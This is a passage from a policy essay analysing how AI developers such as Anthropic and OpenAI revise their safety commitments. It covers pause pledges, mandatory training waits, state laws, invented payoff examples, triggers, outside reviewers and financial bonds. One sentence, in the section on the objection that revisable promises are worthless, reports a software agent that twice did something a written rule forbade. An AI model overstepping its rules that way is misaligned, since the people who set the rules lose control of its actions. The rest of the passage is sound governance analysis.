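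SB 53 would also have been an awkward basis for the case, because the Preparedness Framework didn't clearly require OpenAI to monitor a model during testing. Bonta would have had trouble proving that the company had broken its own rules.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, general consumer law would apply to safety claims in blog posts and interviews as well as in frameworks, so a company would gain less protection by moving a promise out of its compliance document. Lawyers would have a stronger reason to advise executives to promise less everywhere.

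### Mandatory waits and rules for every developer

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed penalties linked to a company's global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). Mathur reports that Amodei's November essay goes beyond fines and calls for regulators to be able to block the training and internal use of models with unacceptable risks, as well as their release. Amodei also wants the law to extend Anthropic's 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days and apply it to every frontier developer.

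According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could lengthen the minimum wait and would set the capability thresholds above which a developer needs better safeguards. The essay suggests no values for these thresholds. A minimum wait that an agency can only lengthen resembles the inflation cap that Athey and colleagues favour, with discretion allowed only in the safer direction.

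Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because a single company that ignores safety standards could endanger the public. A law that applies to every company also removes the best excuse for breaking a promise. In the two-firm example from the discussion of OpenAI's clause, suppose the state fines a careless firm 3. With a careful rival, a careless firm then earns 5 instead of 8, less than the 6 it would earn by being careful. With a careless rival, it earns 1 instead of 4, less than the 2 it would earn by being careful. Each firm earns more by being careful whatever the other does, so neither needs an escape clause or has to guess the other's plans. The penalty has to exceed what a firm gains by being careless. A $1 million fine wouldn't do that for a leading model, but blocking its release would.

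In a September letter, members of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of AI development that third parties could verify, without treating it as a replacement for legislation. Such an agreement could come sooner than a law, but the developers would have to find someone to penalise signatories that break it.

American law can also do little about a developer that doesn't depend on American customers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that state laws apply to any major developer whose models people can use in the state. But a fine may be hard to collect abroad. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months. Suppose American developers produce three new generations a year, and each makes research 1.2 times as fast as the last. By the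 formula used earlier for the 14-day wait, a 90-day wait loses 15 days per generation, or 45 days a year, and would use up a six-month lead in about four years if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. If each generation doubled the speed of research, the lead would last about 16 months. Amodei would combine the wait with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

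Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a stricter bill, which would ban superintelligent AI. It also reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. A ban would leave regulators less room to yield to pressure than a threshold that an agency sets and can revise, but lawmakers would have to define superintelligence in advance.

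Legislators can also be tempted to go back on their commitments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York originally set RAISE penalties at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut both by 90% in March 2026, before the act had taken effect. Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 gives way to any federal law that does so. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei wants a federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. A legislature can still go back on a commitment, but only by a public vote, and a developer that wants the change can't make it alone.

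## Comparing the cases: when a costly revision helps and when it hurts

Changing a promise has hurt AI developers most when many people noticed, and the most noticed changes were not always the most suspicious. The table below lists the AI cases. The approval column shows what approval the developer's own procedure required.

| Case | What changed | Reason given | Distance from the threshold | Approval | How outsiders learned | Known cost to the developer |
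| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Added the clause on riskier rivals; dropped persuasion and some testing promises | OpenAI's safeguards achieve less if a rival has none; persuasion didn't meet its criteria | 16 months before its first Critical rating | Management; the board could reverse it | New text, with an incomplete list of changes | Critical press |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Withdrew the promise to define ASL-4 in advance | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels | 52 days before it activated ASL-3 | Board, after consulting the Trust | A paragraph in the change log | Criticism on release day |
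| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from its security standard | Few employees could steal a model | 8 days | Board, after consulting the Trust | Change log quoting the old wording | Criticism from a few specialists |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed the pause commitment | Rivals wouldn't match it; it distorted risk assessments | Up to two years for security against foreign states; very close for AI research | Board, after consulting the Trust | Announcement, new text and a long public defence | Trust, a year of staff work, bad press |
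| Anthropic, July 2026 | Narrowed the definition on which its promises to delay depend | To detect runaway acceleration, not a steady pace | Not public | Board, after consulting the Trust | New text | None known |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Announced a rewrite of its framework | Models were nearing or crossing thresholds | Two weeks before the Critical rating | Management; the board could reverse it | Announcement without the text | None known from the rewrite itself |
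| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | No text; stopped work beyond what its framework required | Security failures and Astra's hacking ability | At the threshold | Management | Blog posts and press reports | Research delays; a competitive loss it didn't quantify |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No text; delayed its next training run | Time for better security and alignment | No threshold involved | Management | Share prospectus, then Amodei's essay | A delay of at least six weeks to its next model |

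Anthropic drew the most criticism for removing the pause commitment, the change it explained most fully. It drew much less for the insider change, which it made eight days before it had to meet the standard. If the prospect of criticism worked well against the temptation to weaken a commitment, the late change would have drawn more. Part of the difference is that the pause commitment mattered more, and eight cases from two companies can't establish a pattern. But people are much more likely to notice a company dropping its central pledge than to read a footnote about insiders.

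The harm extended beyond the developers. Some Anthropic employees who had vouched for the policy to critics lost credibility when it changed. Any extra danger from a weaker promise falls mostly on the public, who had no say in the change. Rivals lose nothing and may gain an excuse to weaken their own promises.

In every case, insiders judged whether the reasons for a revision were good enough. Anthropic has gone furthest towards changing this. Its April 2026 amendment gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings and power over outside reviews, but those reviews cover Risk Reports, not changes to the policy.

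### An invented example with four situations

A developer has promised to pause if its model crosses a threshold, and the model has now crossed it. The developer is in one of four equally likely situations. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Cost of pausing | Safety benefit of pausing | Right decision, judged in advance | Developer's gain from breaking the promise on the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
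| Ordinary temptation | 6 | 10 | Pause | 1 |
| Threshold drawn wrongly | 6 | 2 | Revise | 5 |
| Rival proceeds regardless | 12 | 10 | Revise | 7 |
| High-stakes temptation | 14 | 16 | Pause | 6 |

The developer would count the safety benefit in full in advance, but when the time comes to decide, it counts only half, because the launch is near and most of the danger falls on other people. In ordinary temptation, it therefore compares a cost of 6 with half the benefit of 10, and gains 1 by breaking its promise. It revises whenever this gain exceeds the revision cost.

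If revising costs nothing, the developer revises every time. That is a mistake in ordinary temptation, where it loses a net benefit of 4, and in high-stakes temptation, where it loses 2. The average loss across the four situations is 1.5. The next table repeats the calculation for higher costs, counting only the harm from wrong decisions.

| Revision cost | When the developer revises | Wrong decisions | Average loss |
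| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Always | Revises in both temptations | 1.5 |
| 3 | Always, except in ordinary temptation | Revises in high-stakes temptation | 0.5 |
| 5.5 | Rival proceeds; high-stakes temptation | Revises in high-stakes temptation; keeps the wrong threshold | 1.5 |
| 6.5 | Rival proceeds | Keeps the wrong threshold | 1.0 |
| 8 | Never | Keeps the wrong threshold; pauses although the rival proceeds | 1.5 |

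Making revision more costly doesn't always improve the developer's decisions. Raising the cost from 3 to 5.5 triples the loss, because the developer no longer corrects the bad threshold but still gives in when the stakes are high. At a cost of 8, the promise is fully binding, and the result is as bad as having no promise.

No single revision cost leads to the right decision in all four situations. The developer gains 5 by correcting a bad threshold and 6 by giving in to high-stakes temptation, so any cost high enough to stop it from giving in also stops the correction. Setting the cost below 5 when an independent reviewer confirms that the threshold was wrong, and between 6 and 7 otherwise, leads the developer to decide correctly every time.

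The reviewer doesn't have to be very reliable. Suppose revising costs 3 with the reviewer's confirmation and 6.5 without it, and the reviewer is wrong with probability p in each situation. When the threshold is bad, the developer keeps it with probability p and loses 4. Under high-stakes temptation, the developer gives in with probability p and loses 2. The average loss is 1.5p, which is below the 0.5 from the best single cost if p is less than a third. Ordinary temptation does no harm even when the reviewer is fooled, because the developer would gain only 1 from revising, less than the cost of 3.

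These averages leave out the revision cost. A fine only transfers money, but lost public trust and wasted staff time benefit nobody. At a cost of 3, the developer revises in three situations out of four, so the average revision cost is 2.25. If all of that is wasted, the total loss is 2.75, which is worse than the 1.5 from a promise that costs nothing to revise. Verification helps here too, because if a reviewer could also confirm what the rival had done, the high cost would apply only to revisions the developer had no good reason to make, and it wouldn't make those.

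The results depend on how strongly the developer is tempted. If it counts the benefit at a quarter instead of half, it gains 10 from giving in to high-stakes temptation and 9.5 from revising when a rival proceeds. Any revision cost high enough to prevent the bad revision then also prevents the good one, unless somebody verifies the rival's conduct.

The comparison also depends on how bad the worst mistake is. Suppose breaking the promise in high-stakes temptation did a net harm of 20 instead of 2, but the developer badly underrated the danger and so was no more tempted than before. The average loss would be 5 at a revision cost of 3, 1 at a cost of 6.5, and 1.5 at a cost of 8. When one wrong release could be catastrophic, a promise that is too rigid is much safer than one that is too easy to change.

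### Stated triggers

A stated trigger is a condition, written in advance, that brings a commitment into force or relaxes it. If outsiders can see whether the developer has met the condition, a developer with a good reason to revise can show that reason and should be penalized less for revising.

Triggers fail when the developer can redefine them or when nobody can check them. Anthropic has twice rewritten its definition of a highly capable model. OpenAI's clause on riskier rivals depends on whether risk would "meaningfully" rise, and only OpenAI judges that. A trigger can also be clear but very unlikely to be met. The newsletter Tech Trenches reported that Anthropic offered in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same, and called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

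OpenAI has since proposed a numerical trigger. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants common standards to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other tests. Each time a model was about to pass a set level, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the lowest level, the developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

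A numerical limit is harder to reinterpret than one stated in words, but this one has problems, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes. Perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, and they don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below the limit while its model became much more capable. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

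Triggers that nobody can override have the opposite problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses promises made by AI agents, but illustrates the danger with the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. People had little chance of calling off a launch once the system had triggered it, which made the threat credible but also meant that a false alarm could have been catastrophic. The paper also describes an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted it instead.

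Automatic triggers are therefore best for actions that people can easily undo. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts is close to this kind of trigger. A mistaken pause wastes only some computing time, so it doesn't matter much if the rule stops work too often. The rule's weakness is that OpenAI can change it without telling anyone.

Some developers avoid triggers because they don't trust themselves to write good ones. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has a private document on circumstances that might call for a unilateral pause, but has very little confidence that he could define them well enough for a commitment. A company in that position could give such a list to an outside evaluator, who would announce if any of the circumstances arose. The company could still decide not to pause, but it would have to explain why, given conditions it had written before it was tempted to continue.

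### Outside verification

The lower revision cost in the example works only if someone outside the company can tell a mistaken threshold from an inconvenient one. No AI developer is known to have asked an outsider to rule on an amendment before adopting it. Anthropic has come closest, with its rules on reviewing Risk Reports and the evaluators who now work inside the company. Amodei says the White House accord of September 2026 advocated similar steps across the industry, so other developers may soon have people who could judge amendments too.

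A reviewer can fail if it depends on the developer for access, money or future work. Williams and Freund accept that few established organisations can do such reviews, but they argue that Anthropic could help create more by committing to work with them, which would be a credible sign of demand. Suitable reviewers may not appear unless companies create that demand.

The reviewer is also most likely to err when errors matter most, because a developer with a lot at stake will prepare its most persuasive case. Suppose the reviewer in the example is always right except in high-stakes temptation, where the developer fools it half the time. The average loss is then 0.25. But if giving in there does a net harm of 20, the average loss rises to 2.5, while a flat cost of 6.5 with no reviewer has an average loss of 1.0. A reviewer's approval should therefore lower the cost of correcting tests, definitions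 and reporting rules, but not the cost of dropping safeguards against the worst outcomes.

### Notice before a change takes effect

A notice period makes a developer announce a change while the old rule still applies. Anthropic's two changes in the spring of 2025 show what it could have prevented. Giving notice can take little extra effort, as with the removal of the pause commitment, because Anthropic had already shown its staff drafts months earlier.

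Notice doesn't help much unless people respond to it. Suppose a pause in the example would last twelve weeks, revising costs nothing, and the developer must give four weeks' notice. The public now gets a third of the pause in both temptations, which reduces the total loss there from 6 to 4. But the developer also pauses needlessly for four weeks when the threshold was wrong or a rival proceeds, which adds 2, so the average loss is still 1.5. The benefit has to come from what other people do in those four weeks, such as employees objecting, evaluators checking the stated reason or legislators asking questions.

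OpenAI gave the longest warning of any developer when it announced its rewrite in August 2026, but it had published no new version by December, so nobody could object to a particular clause. A notice should therefore contain the full text of the amendment. It should also lapse if the developer doesn't adopt the amendment within a month or so of the earliest date it could do so. Otherwise, a developer could keep a draft permanently pending and adopt it when convenient.

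### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

A developer could allow itself to strengthen safeguards immediately but require notice, review or a larger board majority to weaken them, because the temptation is to weaken them.

Revisions often tighten some duties and relax others, as OpenAI's April 2025 revision and Anthropic's March 2025 revision did. A developer could describe almost any such revision as an overall improvement, so its board could vote separately on each change that relaxes a duty.

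Making it hard to loosen safeguards can also discourage a developer from tightening them. Suppose a new safeguard is equally likely to produce a net gain of 4 or a net loss of 6. A company that can drop it after a short trial expects to gain 2, minus the cost of the trial, while a company that must keep it expects to lose 1 and so won't try it. Developers should therefore be able to label a new safeguard as a trial with an end date. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment, could work this way, although Anthropic gave no end date.

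Anthropic's 2026 policy includes one promise that can only make its safeguards stricter. Williams and Freund report that the company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. They think this encourages companies to compete on safety. But developers keep much of their security work secret, so strong evidence will be rare, and Anthropic decides which costs are comparable. Under the rest of the policy, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards for future models and will raise them only if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless.

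### Expiry dates

If a promise lapses on a fixed date unless the developer renews it, the developer can drop a bad one without breaking its word, and outsiders know when to check for a change. Argentina had no such date for its dollar peg, and neither company had one for the promises it revised.

The review date may fall just before the promise matters. People will also trust the promise less as the date approaches, for the same reason that reputation can't restrain a central bank in a known last period. OpenAI came close to this when it wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. This was worse than a calendar date because the review was due just when the company would be most tempted to weaken the promise.

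Expiry dates are more useful for exceptions. OpenAI's clause on riskier rivals does not promise to restore the old safeguards. With a 90-day limit, the stricter safeguards would return unless OpenAI showed every three months that the rival was still careless. A developer could still keep renewing the exception, as the Bank of England's repeated postponements after 1815 show. Each renewal should therefore require fresh evidence, checked by an outsider.

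### Promises about process

A developer can promise to publish a report, get a review or hold a vote without promising what it will decide. Such promises rarely lock a developer in, because it can keep them whatever its rivals do. Outsiders can also easily see whether it has kept them.

A company can keep a reporting commitment badly, however. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in Anthropic's policy forces its Risk Reports to be good, and hopes that people will compare different companies' reports. His account also contains some evidence that reporting changes behaviour. Anthropic published a report in 2025 explaining how its protections against weapons misuse worked, and when staff later considered relaxing some of them, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Having to explain changes adds a small revision cost to everyday practices that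 a framework's amendment procedure doesn't cover.

In the example, a promise to publish leaves the final decision with the developer. If the embarrassment of going ahead after publishing an alarming report would lower its payoff by 3, the developer resists ordinary temptation but not the high-stakes kind. Anthropic's Risk Reports put it close to this position.

Vague wording further weakens promises about process. OpenAI, for example, wrote only that its advisory group "may" review the company's safety decisions. Such promises should specify who reviews a decision, by when, and what they publish.

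### Financial bonds

A developer could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it for breaking a stated promise. Unlike lost public trust, this penalty would fall mainly on the developer and its shareholders. The developer could also set the amount in advance, and the forfeited money could go to a research fund so that it wouldn't be wasted.

The bond would be hard to size. If it is too small, it becomes a fee for breaking the promise, and if it is too large, it causes lock-in. In the example, only amounts between 6 and 7 are right for revisions that no reviewer has confirmed. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion earns about $5.8 billion in six weeks, so a six-week pause that cut its revenue by a tenth would cost about $580 million. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, according to WPXI, and 1 percent of that would be $810 million. Even with that much to lose,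 a developer might find it worthwhile to forfeit the bond when the stakes were highest.

Somebody also has to decide whether the developer broke the promise, and that person shouldn't belong to the fund that would receive the money. A bond therefore still requires outside verification.

As far as is known, no AI developer has posted a bond for a safety promise. The closest thing is Anthropic's share prospectus. It warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors, and a false statement in it about the training delay would carry legal risk. But the law penalises Anthropic for misleading investors, not for changing its plans, so it could legally end the delay early if it said so.

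### "A promise that its author can revise is worthless"

Oliver Habryka raised this objection to Anthropic's policy. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait, comparing it to the written rules its author gives to software agents. One agent twice did something that a rule in capital letters forbade. Tech Trenches concludes that written rules are only requests and only controls built into the code work as laws.

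In the example, a promise that costs 3 to revise reduces the average loss from 1.5 to 0.5, but the cost has to be in the right range. Below 1, it is too low to stop ordinary temptation. Between 5 and 6, it stops the developer from correcting a bad threshold but not from giving in to high-stakes temptation. In both ranges, the promise does no better than none. The cases suggest that real costs have at least sometimes been high enough to matter. Anthropic built and applied its ASL-3 protections while still unsure whether the danger was real. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under its old definition while rewriting the framework, although the rating required stronger safeguards. Both companies could have done these things without a commitment, but they acted as if ignoring the text would have cost them something.

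Habryka's objection is much stronger when people rely on a promise in extreme cases. A moderate revision cost keeps a developer to its promise when the temptation to break it is mild, but fails when the most money is at stake, which is when people were counting on a pause commitment. Employees, legislators and rivals can't see the revision cost, so they have to guess how much temptation it would take for the developer to break the promise. They should rely on the promise for things like regular test reports and not assume that it will stop a release worth billions.

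### "Friction only punishes candour"

Karnofsky worries that criticizing companies every time they loosen a promise makes them afraid to admit mistakes. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. The table at the start of this section gives his worry some support. Anthropic lost more trust by openly removing its pause commitment than by any of its less prominent changes, and OpenAI's advisory group can take careless rivals into account in its ordinary decisions without announcing anything.

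The risk that developers will quietly ignore a promise rather than openly revise it is a reason to raise the expected penalty for concealment. Suppose a developer loses 3 units by revising openly, but is penalized for ignoring its promise only if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the penalty must exceed 15 for open revision to be the better option. If evaluators inside the company raise the chance to 60 percent, a penalty above 5 is enough. California's SB 53 moves in this direction, but its maximum fine is too small to matter much.

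Critics can make the same distinction, as thezvi did when he credited Anthropic's openness but trusted its commitments less afterwards. That seems right, because the credit rewards candour and the loss of trust discourages breaking the next promise. Critics who care about candour should also judge a developer more harshly when it leaves a weakened promise off its list of changes than when it explains the change.

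Outsiders usually can't tell whether a revision is justified, so deterring bad revisions means making good ones somewhat harder too, as in Lohmann's model. Developers can reduce the burden on good revisions by letting an independent reviewer confirm their reasons, and a company that refuses has less reason to complain when people assume the worst.

Companies that never made a promise avoid this friction. A developer with no pause commitment to remove in 2026 lost no trust over removing one, even if it was less careful than Anthropic. Critics can partly correct for this by comparing what companies do as well as what they withdraw, but only a legal minimum would bind a developer that prefers to promise nothing.
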